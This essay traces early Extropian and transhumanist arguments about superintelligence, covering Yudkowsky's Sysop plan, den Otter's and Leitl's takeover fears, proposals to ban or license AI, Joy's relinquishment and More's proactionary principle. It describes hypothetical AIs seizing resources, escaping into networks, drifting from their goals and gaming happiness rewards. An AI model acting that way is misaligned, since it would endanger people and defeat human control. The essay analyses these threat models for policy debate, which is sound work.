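By Yudkowsky's account, he and den Otter agreed that the motives of an advanced AI were "a coinflip" and that nobody could force it to obey, even by writing its source code. Yudkowsky still wanted to build one quickly. He had in mind a "Sysop", a single superintelligence that would run the solar system like a computer's operating system, giving everyone as much freedom as possible while stopping them from harming one another. Den Otter called superhuman AI "Russian roulette" and would switch one on only when there was nothing left to lose, for instance if runaway nanomachines were already consuming the planet.

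Den Otter did not believe that a machine built to be kind would stay kind. He argued that an AI would have to evolve to become superintelligent, and that it would have to survive to achieve any goal. Controlling its surroundings would help it survive, but other intelligent beings are hard to control. The machine would therefore come to judge people as threats or benefits and treat them accordingly.

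Yudkowsky answered that a program rewriting itself is not evolving, and that an AI would have no history of the competition and selection that had made people selfish. He also thought it absurd that a machine built to protect people would destroy them because they might get in the way of protecting people.

Yudkowsky was right about evolution, but the argument from survival does not depend on it. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to keep running and to gain control, which Bostrom later called instrumental convergence. Den Otter granted that a Sysop would presumably be safe if it kept its original goal, but he feared that a glitch, or something nobody yet understood about alien minds, would make it drop that goal. Yudkowsky accepted that other goals might interfere. Their underlying disagreement was about how likely a goal is to survive repeated rewriting, and neither had any evidence.

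In a passage from the thread "Keeping AI at bay" that Yudkowsky quoted on 30 April 2001, Leitl wrote that he did not care what AIs wanted if they were big, fast and growing exponentially, and had agendas of their own. He expected them to be like this if they were "subject to evolutionary constraints". He endorsed the computer scientist Bill Joy's recent call to give up such research, at least as far as waiting "until we're ready".

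The next day Leitl explained how he thought the disaster would happen. Hardware was improving faster than programmers' ability to use it, so bad software was wasting more and more of the world's networked computing power. Someone would eventually breed programs by variation and selection until one used that power far better. If it got into the network, people would soon lose control of it, and might die "as a simple side effect of the new ecology's metabolism". The program could kill people without hating them, just by taking over what they need to live.

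Sandberg pointed out that Leitl had assumed a sudden jump in the quality of software, and Leitl cheerfully admitted it. If software improves gradually, people put spare computing power to use as it appears, so a newcomer finds no huge reserve to seize. Leitl also imagined programs competing for survival in the wild, whereas companies now build their leading models by adjusting a network's parameters in small steps to reduce its errors. His warning about evolved machines therefore applies to these models only loosely, though his point that indifference is enough to kill people does not depend on how a machine is made.

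### Upload people first

By "ready", Leitl meant that people should be less vulnerable. If they could upload themselves to computers, they would think as fast as the machines and no longer depend on the Earth's ecology. But he thought uploading was much harder than AI. The brain has no clean design that an engineer can copy in outline, so the first uploads would have to simulate individual neurons. They would run many orders of magnitude slower than an AI that had evolved to suit the same hardware. AI would therefore probably come first unless someone held it back.

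Den Otter had a more detailed plan. Researchers would test uploading on rodents, dogs and monkeys, then use powerful computers without general intelligence to upload a group of people together. The uploads might be shot into space in separate "escape capsules", so that any fighting between them would happen there.

Yudkowsky thought it physically implausible to keep a thousand uploads in step. If only one of them could win, each had a 0.1% chance, compared with about 30% with a Sysop. When den Otter asked about the 30%, Yudkowsky admitted he had pulled it "out of thin air", but he defended a range of 10% to 70%, arguing that nobody knew enough to justify a figure outside it. But ignorance doesn't rule out a lower probability. If a good outcome needs four independent things to go right, and each has a 50% chance, the chance of a good outcome is about 6%.

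Yudkowsky then compared the two plans as gambles for matter to compute with. AI offered a 10% to 70% chance of 10⁴⁷ particles, roughly one person's share of the solar system. Uploading offered between a one-in-a-billion and a one-in-a-thousand chance of all 10⁵⁶ particles. On average, the AI gamble is worth at most 7 × 10⁴⁶ particles and uploading at least 10⁴⁷, so uploading is the better gamble by his own figures. His case for AI therefore also depended on the claim that a thousand times as much mass is not a thousand times as much fun, which seems right for nearly everyone. Den Otter replied that only a superintelligence could know whether that was true.

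### Persuasion, coercion and a ban

Dan Fabulich, whose address suggests he studied or worked at Yale, asked what "curbed" meant in practice. Den Otter proposed that concerned people approach the leading AI scientists and their funders and explain that their work might wipe out humanity. He thought most of them were naive rather than evil and would probably listen. With luck, he thought, everyone could agree on mass uploading with the help of some weak AI. If not, he wrote, "one would have to resort to more, um, *coercive* means", which he left to the reader's imagination.

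This plan has a serious flaw. When Yudkowsky warned that den Otter's own group might provoke enough opposition to keep it from getting uploading technology, den Otter replied that government bans "should be no problem for a dedicated group". But a dedicated group of AI researchers could evade a ban just as well, and could ignore a polite visit even more easily. Private coercion is also worse than law by extropian standards, because nobody votes for it and no court reviews it.

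Leitl turned to regulation in June 2002, in a thread called "fluffy funny or hungry beaver?". He wanted fewer experiments with self-improving programs while people remained vulnerable, and faster work on technologies that would protect them. He drew the line at "human-level all purpose AI", since programs at the level of insects or small mammals seemed fairly safe to him. Later that day he wrote that research on critical seed AI "needs to be regulated for the duration of the vulnerability window". He used "critical" roughly as it is used of nuclear reactors, to mean the point at which a reaction, in this case self-improvement, sustains itself.

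On 9 June Leitl used the phrase "critical AI research ban". He treated enforcement as a separate matter that people would address "in due time". He wrote that an AI about to go critical should be shut down or blown up, and its makers reported to the "Turing police", who hunt illegal AIs in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*.

Leitl wanted a ban for libertarian reasons. He trusted nobody "who goes on two legs" to build a runaway AI. A superintelligence in control of the hardware could enforce its rules absolutely, which human authorities cannot do, and he thought absolute enforcement was evil whatever the rules were. More's Principles had opposed dangerous concentrations of power, and Leitl used the same principle to support a ban.

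Yudkowsky saw no moral difference between a machine that makes a gun fail and a law that threatens the gunman with prison, except that the machine works better and frightens people less. That is fair if the rule is good, but people can break, evade or repeal a bad law, and Leitl did not want to lose that protection.

Yudkowsky had a stronger argument about enforcement, which he called "the crux of the entire issue". If a vote could make dangerous AI disappear, he asked, why not vote to ban all existential risks? He repeatedly demanded a concrete scenario, and Leitl replied that he had none. Leitl had once sketched a plan in which a few uploads would delay improving themselves while they scanned millions of other people, but he now called it "idiotic".

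Rafal Smigrodzki, another subscriber, pointed out that Leitl was attacking projects he also dismissed as hopeless. Leitl agreed that no current project was a threat, but said the ideas were dangerous because they might motivate someone more capable. If he thought the present efforts had a chance, he said, "I'd use plastique, not words." This was probably bravado, but both he and den Otter had left enforcement out of their plans and talked of force instead.

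### What delay might cost

Yudkowsky's main reply was that people would certainly create AI as long as humanity survived, so a ban could only delay it. The delay might last until nanotechnology killed most people on Earth or everything in the solar system. He argued that facing the risk from AI sooner would leave less time for something else to destroy humanity first. He was by then planning to build Friendly AI, and he thought people should develop it before nanotechnology because it would help more with nanotechnology than nanotechnology would help with it. Daniel Ust added the more personal objection that anyone who died before uploading existed would miss the singularity.

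In 2001 Yudkowsky accused Joy, and by implication Leitl, of being unable to tolerate any existential risk. He wrote that such a person would choose a plan with a 1% chance of no risk and a 99% chance of a 60% risk over a plan with a known 20% risk. The first plan is worse because its overall risk is 59.4%.

The arithmetic is correct, but Yudkowsky chose the 1%. If a ban that works removes the risk and a ban that fails leaves a 60% risk, the two plans are equally dangerous when the ban has a two-in-three chance of working, and the ban is safer when its chance is higher. Hardly anyone would dispute that a nearly hopeless ban with bad side effects is a mistake, which is all the example shows. The disagreement was over whether a ban on AI was nearly hopeless.

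The appeal to nanotechnology looks weaker now than it did then. No self-replicating nanomachines have appeared in the quarter-century since, so waiting would not have brought on the disaster Yudkowsky feared. Nor did anyone build the seed AI that he considered a realistic possibility before 2015, so a ban passed in 2000 would have stopped almost nothing for a decade. In 2002 Hal Finney, the programmer who had argued with Hanson in 1998, told the list that both Leitl and Yudkowsky seemed to expect significant progress soon, with little evidence for it.

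Yudkowsky also argued that a slowdown would affect non-profit and university research before commercial research, commercial research before military research, and liberal democracies before rogue states, so the most careful builders would fall behind the least careful.

### Debuggers, basements and data centres

Fabulich thought it would be impossible even to draft a ban. Yudkowsky's plan for a seed AI began with a better programming language and a really good debugger, the tool programmers use to find faults in their code. "Are you gonna outlaw debuggers?" Fabulich asked. "Just 'smart' debuggers?" He raised the same difficulty about self-optimising compilers, a compiler being a program that turns a programmer's text into something a computer can run. These are ordinary, useful products, and an inspector could not tell from them that their owner was working towards superintelligence. He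 added that once computers were big enough, someone could search for an AI by brute force.

Ames (2002) made a similar objection to Leitl, arguing that it was "literally impossible to curtail experimentation in this area" because millions of computers around the world could easily run the dangerous experiments. Yudkowsky also thought Leitl's preferred order of events was absurd, because any world with enough computing power to upload millions of people would have enough "lying around in the basement" for someone to build an AI. Preventing that would take a world government in control of every computer.

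These were good arguments in 2000, when nobody knew how to build such an AI and it seemed that one clever programmer might do it at home. They are weaker now because companies train their most capable models on enormous numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make, in data centres that cost billions of dollars and use as much electricity as a town or a city. A law can therefore limit the computing power used to train one model, without having to define a seed AI. Any useful limit would be far above the computing power that a debugger uses on a laptop.

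Fabulich's point about brute force now supports the case for regulation, since anyone who substitutes computing power for insight needs the machines that are hardest to hide. Ames's millions of scattered computers are a poor replacement for a data centre, because the chips in a large training run have to exchange data constantly and very fast.

The order in which Yudkowsky expected regulation to slow developers has also partly reversed. Universities and charities can rarely afford to train a leading model, so a limit on model size would restrict the richest companies first and leave most academic work unaffected. He is still right about armies and rogue states, because a government can build a data centre and keep inspectors out.

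Leitl guessed better than his critics here. He wrote in 2002 that the threshold for a dangerous AI was so high that a secret project was unlikely to succeed and stay secret, and he doubted that the group that crossed it would be very small. Smigrodzki had worried about a few programmers with workstations in an autocratic state. The state itself is now a bigger problem than the programmers, since it can pay for the hardware.

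Some of the old objections still apply. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power, so a fixed limit on computing power allows more capable models every year. A finished model also needs far less hardware to run than to train, and once someone has copied it, closing the data centre does not remove the copy. Fabulich's question still applies fully if lawmakers try to ban self-improvement rather than large training runs, because AI systems that write and correct code are smart debuggers, and their makers use them to build the next model.

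### Hibbard's public movement

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wanted governments to regulate AI through ordinary law, with voters' support, which neither den Otter nor Leitl had proposed. His *SIAI critique* targeted the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where Yudkowsky worked. Hibbard argued that organisations build their own values into their AIs, so a corporation's AI would pursue profit and a government's would pursue political and military power. He thought that only a strong public movement could push governments to make these organisations protect everyone's interests, and that an agency would have to monitor AI development and enforce the rules.

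He expected well-meaning researchers to make the breakthroughs, but he did not think they could solve the problem on their own. Wealthy organisations would read the results, buy them or hire the people who produced them, and governments might seize the results. Den Otter's plan to persuade the leading scientists would fail because the scientists would not control their discoveries.

In May 2003 Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to "name one specific regulation", in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe singularity. Yudkowsky said that no previous advocate of regulation had managed to do this. Hibbard replied that unsafe AI was highly probable without regulation, and that he did not claim to know all the answers about how to regulate. This is a respectable reason to start looking for rules, but it doesn't show that any rule would help.

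Their technical disagreement shows how hard it would have been to write one. In 2001 Hibbard had proposed that a superintelligence should learn from rewards tied to human happiness, which it would recognise in faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the world with molecular smiley faces. In June 2006 Hibbard answered that a system clever enough to rule the world would not be so stupid, and would classify things as people generally do. Yudkowsky said it could easily tell a smiley face from a human being, but might still count both as happiness. More intelligence would not correct that, because a picture contains no information about how the machine's makers would want it classified.

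Yudkowsky had the stronger argument in this exchange. In a 2004 paper, Hibbard had already replaced part of his own 2001 design, the fixed recognition of human emotions, with continued learning. A law requiring the 2001 method would have forced companies to use a design that its inventor had partly abandoned within three years. An agency with power to inspect and stop projects would have stayed useful longer than a law prescribing how to build a kind machine.

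The Singularity Institute's supporters held a conference, the Singularity Summit, in 2006. Hibbard (2006), in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, complained beforehand that none of the speakers seemed likely to argue for regulation. He wanted a movement like those for consumer safety and the environment, and treaties on intelligent weapons like those on nuclear, chemical and biological ones. But he rejected a total ban on radical new technologies, a position he attributed to the environmental writer Bill McKibben. He thought it would be shameful to lose the benefits and impossible to get every government to agree. He considered James Hughes the obvious person to speak for regulation and could not understand why the organisers had left Hughes out.

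### Hughes and the licensing of superpowers

Hughes, who had helped run the World Transhumanist Association, spoke the following year at the second summit, held in San Francisco in September 2007. About 600 people attended, according to Bailey (2007) in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*. In his talk, Hughes described technoprogressives, who shared his wish for democratic oversight of new technology, as "kind of lefty transhumanists" (Hughes, 2007, *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*).

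Hughes agreed with his audience that AGI was likely and probably very dangerous. He thought Friendly AI was a good project but would not rely on it, because a machine's motivations can drift and the machine could edit them. He also objected to what he saw as a religious streak in the movement, the hope that "three guys in their shorts" in a laboratory would save the world. He said that people who worry sensibly about nuclear war work on arms control and international policing, and he wanted the same for AI.

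Hughes's first concern was programs loose on the internet. The Storm Worm had just infected up to two million machines, and it attacked the computers of researchers who tried to examine it. Hughes wanted governments and security firms to extend their virus-tracking networks to look for self-willed machine intelligence and prepare defences against it. He also pointed to the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, under which some forty countries restricted trade in cryptographic software, expert systems and supercomputers.

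He then suggested that the owner of an AI as dangerous as a car should need a licence, as a driver does. If only governments should own nuclear weapons, perhaps only governments should own superintelligences above a certain level. Some kinds of technology should perhaps be banned altogether, he added, since it might not always be "better to be dead than to delay the Singularity".

Hughes came much closer than Hibbard to meeting Yudkowsky's challenge. His best example was export controls on supercomputers, which customs officers can enforce without knowing what intelligence is. His licensing scheme needed a way to measure how dangerous a system was, but he did not offer one. His detectors might catch a program spreading between computers, but they would miss one that stayed inside its maker's laboratory. Hughes also acknowledged that the police would probably need AI to catch AI, and might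 have little control over it.

Government ownership also conflicts with Hibbard's warning that governments would teach their AIs to seek political and military power. Hughes wanted the most dangerous abilities under "accountable democratic governance", but some of the governments able to afford a superintelligence are not democracies. Even an elected government might not stay accountable for long if it owned a machine more capable than all its voters, courts and rivals. Hughes also wanted people to enhance their own intelligence aggressively so that they would be harder to dominate, much as den Otter and Leitl had hoped that people could improve themselves before the machines overtook them.

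## Bill Joy's call for relinquishment and Max More's proactionary principle

Eugene Leitl's wish to wait "until we're ready" was partly an endorsement of Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who had written much of the Berkeley version of Unix. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an article in the April issue of Wired, Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could wipe out humanity, and that people should give up some of the research, which he called relinquishment.

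### Knowledge as a weapon

Joy dated his unease to 1998, when he met Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar. He had thought of intelligent robots as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor. He estimated that computers would be a million times as powerful by 2030, which he thought was enough to build a machine as intelligent as a person.

Joy worried that all three technologies could produce things that copy themselves. A bomb explodes only once, but a self-replicating microbe, nanomachine or robot can spread from a single mistake. Nuclear weapons also required rare materials and closely guarded information. Joy thought the new technologies would need neither, so a small group could cause a catastrophe with knowledge alone. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Companies were also developing these technologies for profit and had no financial incentive to publicise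 the dangers.

Joy considered two alternatives before settling on relinquishment. One was moving into space, but that would leave most people behind, and those who left might still face the danger. The other was Eric Drexler's proposed shield of defensive nanomachines, a kind of immune system for the Earth. Joy feared that it might attack living things, as a faulty immune system attacks the body.

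Joy took as his model the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, which it reasoned were hard to invent but easy for others to copy. A treaty on biological weapons followed in 1972 and one on chemical weapons in 1993. Joy wanted inspections like those for biological weapons, but on an "unprecedented scale", new protection for trade secrets so that companies could bear the scrutiny, and an oath for scientists, who would report violations even if doing so caused them serious personal harm. He admitted that inspection gets harder the more the forbidden work resembles permitted work.

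Joy's proposal was more of a plan than anyone on the Extropians list had offered, but he didn't specify which experiments he wanted stopped. The ban on biological weapons is also a weaker precedent than he made it sound. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme. Few companies had any commercial use for such weapons, whereas nearly all of them can use better software.

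His argument about knowledge fits AI badly while training takes a data centre, but better once a small group can copy the finished model.

### The Stanford symposium

On 1 April 2000 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter chaired a debate at Stanford on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* lists Joy, Kurzweil, Hans Moravec, the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle and Kevin Kelly of Wired among the speakers. According to The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, an eyewitness report, 700 to 800 people came. Hofstadter told them he had stacked the panel because he didn't want another debate about whether machines could be conscious.

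In the transcript of *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, Moravec compared the new technologies to dynamite, which he said anyone can learn to make and societies have found ways to cope with. If somebody released an engineered disease, he expected a thousand times as many people to work on stopping it as had worked on creating it. He put the chance of halting the technologies at "essentially zero", because they need no special materials and every small improvement helps one company grow at another's expense. He said people would make some of the choices about how to use them by trial and error.

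Moravec also compared society's defences to immune systems, which evolved after the first pathogens. The comparison is less comforting than he intended, because immune systems evolved through the deaths of countless organisms that lacked good ones, and humanity has no other population to replace it if its defences fail.

Merkle argued that if responsible people held back, someone with a different view of the world might develop the technology first. Joy asked him whether nanotechnology was mainly offensive or defensive, and the eyewitness thought Merkle answered evasively. The question mattered because Merkle's and Moravec's case depended on defence keeping up with attack. Kurzweil made the audience laugh by reading out a mock press release in which Joy gave up all work on computers, but half an hour later he conceded that going full speed ahead on everything would probably be naive.

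### More's answer to Joy

More published his reply, the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), on 7 May. He argued that relinquishment was unworkable and unethical. Eleven days later he sent the media a press release with the same message, *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (More, 2000).

More argued that relinquishment was unworkable because six billion people would never agree to it. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and fairly easy to detect, and the technologies Joy wanted to relinquish also promised cures and wealth. If responsible people gave them up and others did not, the result would be "unilateral disarmament". More therefore wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster and work on defences as they went.

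Max More's ethical argument was that people were already dying. He called ageing and death the "serial extinction of humanity" and could not see how anyone could justify prolonging it. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which the possibility of an infinite loss makes belief in God seem a small precaution. Joy's argument depended on relinquishment doing little harm and greatly reducing the danger, but More thought it would deprive billions of people of cures and had practically no chance of success.

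More acknowledged the danger from AI. He thought genetic engineering was an insignificant threat compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI, and he wanted "preventative measures against rogue AIs", though he didn't describe any. He mainly hoped that people would absorb the new intelligence into their own bodies and organisations quickly enough to avoid a contest between humans and machines.

More also made a claim that his argument didn't need. He wrote that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, it might not be the most ethical choice for people who value the unfettered search for knowledge. A person may accept that risk for himself, as a mountaineer does, but More was accepting it for everyone, including people who would put survival first.

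*Wired*'s readers were less hostile to Joy than the extropians were. In *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a subscriber to the Extropians list reported that the magazine had printed replies from 85 readers. He had expected attacks on Joy and was disappointed that most of the replies were favourable.

### Broad and fine-grained relinquishment

Kurzweil agreed with Joy about the dangers and often defended him against people who thought the technologies impossible. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) explained that they disagreed over how much to give up. Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, wanted to abandon all modern technology. Kurzweil took Joy to want to abandon whole fields, such as nanotechnology. He rejected both kinds of relinquishment. He argued that nanotechnology was simply the result of making everything smaller, which thousands of projects were doing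 for different reasons, and that a ban would drive the work underground and leave it to the least responsible people.

He favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers give up a particular dangerous design but continue working on the rest of the field. He cited the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to prepare society for nanotechnology, and which asked researchers not to build machines that could copy themselves in a natural environment. Merkle had proposed a "broadcast architecture", in which a machine has to fetch the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server.

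Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences work. People had feared that viruses would destroy the networks they infected, but the damage came to less than a tenth of 1% of the benefits of computing. He granted that computer viruses do not kill people, and argued that society would respond far more vigorously to something that did. But antivirus companies learned from thousands of infections that killed no one, and society would have no such experience to draw on when it responded to the first deadly replicator.

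The Foresight Institute drafted its nanotechnology guidelines at a workshop in Monterey in February 1999 and released them in June 2000. The participants recommended that replicating machines depend on an artificial "vitamin" found nowhere in nature, and that designers encrypt the blueprint so that any copying error scrambles it. They preferred self-regulation, following the biologists who had adopted rules for recombinant DNA, and expected the guidelines to eventually become specific enough to be written into law. Merkle said in the institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000) that democracies had to continue the research, partly to pre-empt secret work by undemocratic regimes. Joy took part in a review session that May and suggested requiring developers to carry insurance.

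The participants declined to endorse any treaty. They wrote that a 100% effective ban might remove the danger, but that under a 99.99% effective ban the remaining 0.01% would build the technology. This is a good argument about deliberate attacks, because people who evade a ban are likely to include those who want a weapon, but it is much weaker about accidents. Suppose 10,000 laboratories each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal accident every year. The chance of at least one such accident in a year is about 63%. If a ban closes all but one laboratory, and that one becomes a hundred times as careless, the chance falls to 1%. If a defence is possible, closing laboratories that might have found it is a real loss. But runaway AI is mostly a fear about accidents, so More's talk of disarmament doesn't address much of that fear.

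Fine-grained relinquishment works best when engineers can remove the dangerous feature and keep the useful one. Nanotechnology turned out to be a good case, since Drexler concluded by 2004 that molecular factories wouldn't need free-living replicators. AI is a harder case because the abilities customers pay for, such as planning, writing code and solving unfamiliar problems, would also make a hostile machine dangerous. Developers can still relinquish specific practices, such as letting a model copy itself or train its successor without permission.

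By the autumn Joy was saying people had misread him as wanting to ban research. According to a Foresight Institute news digest, he told one conference he was only asking for common sense. But he had written of "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", which seems hard to do without stopping some research. Kurzweil told another meeting that preventing the disaster Joy feared would mean stopping nearly all technological development, probably under a militaristic state.

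### From Joy to the Vital Progress Summit

The extropians came to see Joy as one of many opponents. Extropy Institute put him among the "voices of reaction", with Prince Charles and Christian opponents of embryo research, in its introduction to the June 2001 Extro-5 conference, reprinted in its *Conferences & Summits*. It also announced a "cultural counter-offensive" there. But the programme included a panel on keeping superintelligence friendly, with Yudkowsky and Sandberg.

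President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics had published *Beyond Therapy*, a report wary of using biotechnology to enhance healthy people. Extropy Institute responded with the Vital Progress Summit, an online debate held from 15 to 29 February 2004. The Institute's *Artists for Smart Biotechnology! Press Release* (2004) named two targets, the Council's report and the precautionary principle. The organisers accused opponents of biotechnology of using the principle to turn people against research.

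Kurzweil (2004) returned to Joy's proposal in *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, where he repeated his case against broad relinquishment and called "unfriendly" AI the most daunting danger. He wanted defensive technology to be society's highest priority, and argued that relinquishing whole fields was the surest way never to develop such defenses.

More wrote the proactionary principle out of these discussions. More, in *The Proactionary Principle*, offered seven factors for public comment. In *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), the version of that July, he announced nine components and listed ten. More (2005), in *The Proactionary Principle*, asked the extropy-chat list for comments in November on a draft that numbered ten correctly and added respect for people's different values. These are the ten in his *The Proactionary Principle* (2008):

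1. *Guard the freedom to innovate.* Those who want to restrict a new technology bear the burden of proof.
2. *Use best objective methods.* Decision-makers rely on science, explicit forecasts and disinterested experts, and disclose how they made the forecasts.
3. *Be comprehensive.* They consider every reasonable alternative, including doing nothing, and count the opportunities lost by abandoning a technology.
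4. *Embrace input.* They take account of everyone who may be affected.
5. *Simplify.* They use methods no more complex than necessary.
6. *Prioritize and triage.* They put immediate threats before remote ones, proven threats before hypothetical ones, and irreversible effects before passing ones.
7. *Apply measures proportionally.* They consider restrictions only if the possible harm has both significant probability and severity, and keep them as narrow as they can be and still work.
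8. *Respect diversity in values.* They let people make their own informed trade-offs where feasible.
9. *Treat symmetrically.* They judge technological risks on the same basis as natural ones.
10. *Revisit and refresh.* They arrange to review the decision after conditions may have changed, but soon enough to correct it.

Most careful regulators would accept most of this list. The real quarrel is over the first and seventh components.

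### Who has to prove what

More quoted three versions of the precautionary principle. Under the Wingspread Declaration of 1998, people should take precautions when an activity threatens harm, even before scientists have fully established the cause, and the activity's proponent bears the burden of proof. A stricter version, which More did not attribute to anyone, permits no new technology until someone proves scientifically that it will harm neither health nor the environment. Under the milder Rio Declaration of 1992, scientific uncertainty about a threat of serious or irreversible damage is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures.

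More thought every version inadequate. His best objection is that restrictions can also hurt people. A regulator who imagines the worst a new pesticide could do, and assumes that refusing it is harmless, overlooks the crops that would be lost without it. Kevin Kelly, who had been on the Stanford panel, made the same point about the hidden harms of inaction on his blog, The Technium.

Max More overreached when he claimed that the precautionary principle would have prevented electricity and X-rays. That follows only from the version that demands proof of no harm, a standard that even ordinary technologies such as the bicycle could not meet. Under the Rio version, a government could have allowed X-rays and required lead screens.

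Suppose a company asks to train an AI model with ten times the computing power of any before it.

| | Precautionary principle (Wingspread) | Proactionary principle (2008) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must prove what? | The company must show that the run is safe enough | Opponents must show that severe harm is significantly probable |
| What counts as a cost? | Mainly possible harm to health and the environment | That harm, plus the medicine, knowledge and income lost by restricting the run |
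| When does work stop? | Before training starts, until the company proves its case | After opponents prove theirs, and only as far as necessary |

The best evidence about what a model can do comes from testing it after training. Before training, the company can't prove that the model will be safe, nor can its opponents prove that it will be dangerous. A strict reading of the Wingspread statement would therefore block the training run, while More's principle would allow it.

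The company will also know far more than its opponents, because it has the test results from its earlier models. If outsiders have to prove the danger, the company gains by withholding the worst results. Max More wanted decision-makers to disclose their forecasting procedures, but he did not require innovators to hand over their data.

His sixth and seventh components can also conflict. Suppose that delaying the run for a year would remove a risk of human extinction, but a million people would die because medicines arrived later. With eight billion people alive, the delay prevents more deaths than it causes, on average, if the risk is above 1 in 8,000. At 1 in 1,000, it prevents an expected eight million deaths and causes one million. In the sixth component, More prefers the measure with the highest expected value, which here is the delay. In the seventh, he allows regulators to consider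 restrictions only if the probability is "significant", without giving a figure. A regulator who thinks 1 in 1,000 is insignificant would therefore not consider the delay.

### When one mistake is too many

Joy had written of self-replicating nanomachines that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents", and this remains the most serious objection to More's principle. More wanted people to learn "by acting" and to deal with bad side effects through compensation and remediation, but nobody could do either after an accident that killed everyone.

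Legal liability fails for the same reason. Joy cited David Forrest's argument that no nanotechnology developer could ever cover the cost of destroying the biosphere. The insurance Joy suggested to the Foresight Institute has the same problem, because no insurer could pay such a claim.

A good safety record is also weak evidence of safety. If every large training run carried a 5% risk of killing everyone, there would still be a 36% chance of completing twenty runs without a disaster, and people would then have twenty successes and no proven threat. More's principle of giving proven threats priority over hypothetical ones is sensible for pesticides, but complete proof that a machine can cause human extinction would come too late to act on.

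More wrote very little about irreversible harm. In the sixth component he ranked irreversible or persistent effects above transient ones, but only for choosing among measures to reduce side effects. Irreversibility didn't shift the burden of proof or lower the probability of harm that opponents must show. He didn't mention human extinction in the 2004, 2005 or 2008 versions, although he had discussed it at length in his reply to Joy. His examples were apples, chlorine and genetically modified crops, where mistakes are limited and people can usually correct them.

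Two details of Max More's principle help his critics. He discounts a harm according to how feasible it is to adapt to it, so extinction gets no discount, because nobody can adapt to it. In 2008 he added that reviews should come soon enough for "effective and affordable corrective action". If an AI could get out of control within days of training, that review would have to take place before the training run.

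### Whether the principle allows a ban

More's principle can support a ban. He preferred remediation to prohibition where a technology has mixed effects, but he allowed restrictions, which could include a ban if nothing narrower would work. He also did not rule out regulatory agencies, writing that, "if involved", they should use his principle. Biological weapons would easily fail his tests. So would nanomachines able to reproduce in the wild, since engineers could make safer designs that did the same work. In 2000 he had accepted that people might voluntarily give up such nanomachines.

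A ban on superintelligence is much harder to justify under the proactionary principle. The harm is severe enough, but supporters would have to prove that it was significantly probable and that the ban would work. If global relinquishment has practically no chance of success, as More believed, a ban fails the test because it imposes burdens without preventing the harm. Somebody who puts the risk at 10% and thinks governments can police data centres could apply the same ten components and support a ban, provided that governments reviewed it periodically. The probability of harm was still in dispute in 2023, when More applied the principle to a proposed six-month pause in AI training.

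Under Max More's proactionary principle, supporters of a ban must prove their case first, so they would probably succeed only after a frightening near miss, and there may not be one. He could have avoided this problem by putting the burden of proof on innovators wherever the harm would be irreversible and keeping his own rule for everything else. That would have brought him close to the Rio version of the precautionary principle, which he had rejected along with the other versions.

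## How Eliezer Yudkowsky went from building superintelligence to opposing it

Max More thought the opponents of a new technology should have to prove that it was dangerous. In the 1990s Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted even less restraint on AI than that. He now believes that nobody should build a superintelligence and that governments should stop anyone who tries. The change took more than twenty years, and he described most of it in his posts and essays.

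### As fast as possible

In November 1996, when he was seventeen, Yudkowsky told the Extropians list about his essay "Staring into the Singularity". In *Sites* (1996), he gave its advice as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" In the essay's opening lines, which Papworth copied to her blog in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (2005), he extrapolated computing speeds to a singularity in 2021 and added, "But personally, I'd like to do it sooner."

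Yudkowsky wanted to build superintelligence quickly for two reasons. He didn't know what life was for, and he wanted a mind that could find out. In January 1999 he told the list that the answer might be "some kind of exotic knot of energy". He also feared a war fought with nanotechnology. Den Otter quoted a March 1999 post in which Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving. He thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a seed AI but expected the war before 2015, so the war would come first unless somebody sped up AI. That December he described the purpose of AI as partly "ending human history before it gets ugly".

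Others had made both arguments before him. According to lukeprog (*AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012), I. J. Good suggested in 1982 that people might first build an ultraintelligent machine and then ask it to solve philosophical problems, including ethical ones. Hans Moravec argued in 1988 for rushing towards AI because a virus, an asteroid or something else would eventually destroy a less capable civilisation. But Good had also written in 1959 that the important thing would be to give machines "the aim of serving human beings", and the young Yudkowsky rejected this idea.

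Nick Bostrom put a similar proposal to Yudkowsky in December 1998. Bostrom pointed out that some very intelligent people are wicked, so builders should give a superintelligence strong moral drives and make it value human survival. Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that nobody could define "human" well enough, and that a machine with an overly rigid definition might keep people alive forever but forbid them to upload themselves or even relieve their boredom. Errors in the starting values might also grow as the machine improved itself. He wanted a machine that looked for correct answers, and he thought it would be immoral even to ensure that it was kind to people. Bostrom replied that the universe had enough resources for generosity, and that he would not vote for "our own martyrdom".

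Yudkowsky still thinks, as he did in 1998, that nobody knows how to write down what people value and that small mistakes could be fatal. At the time, he took this as a reason to leave the values out, because he trusted an intelligent enough mind to find the right ones. He no longer trusts it to do so, and he now sees the same difficulty as a reason not to build superintelligence.

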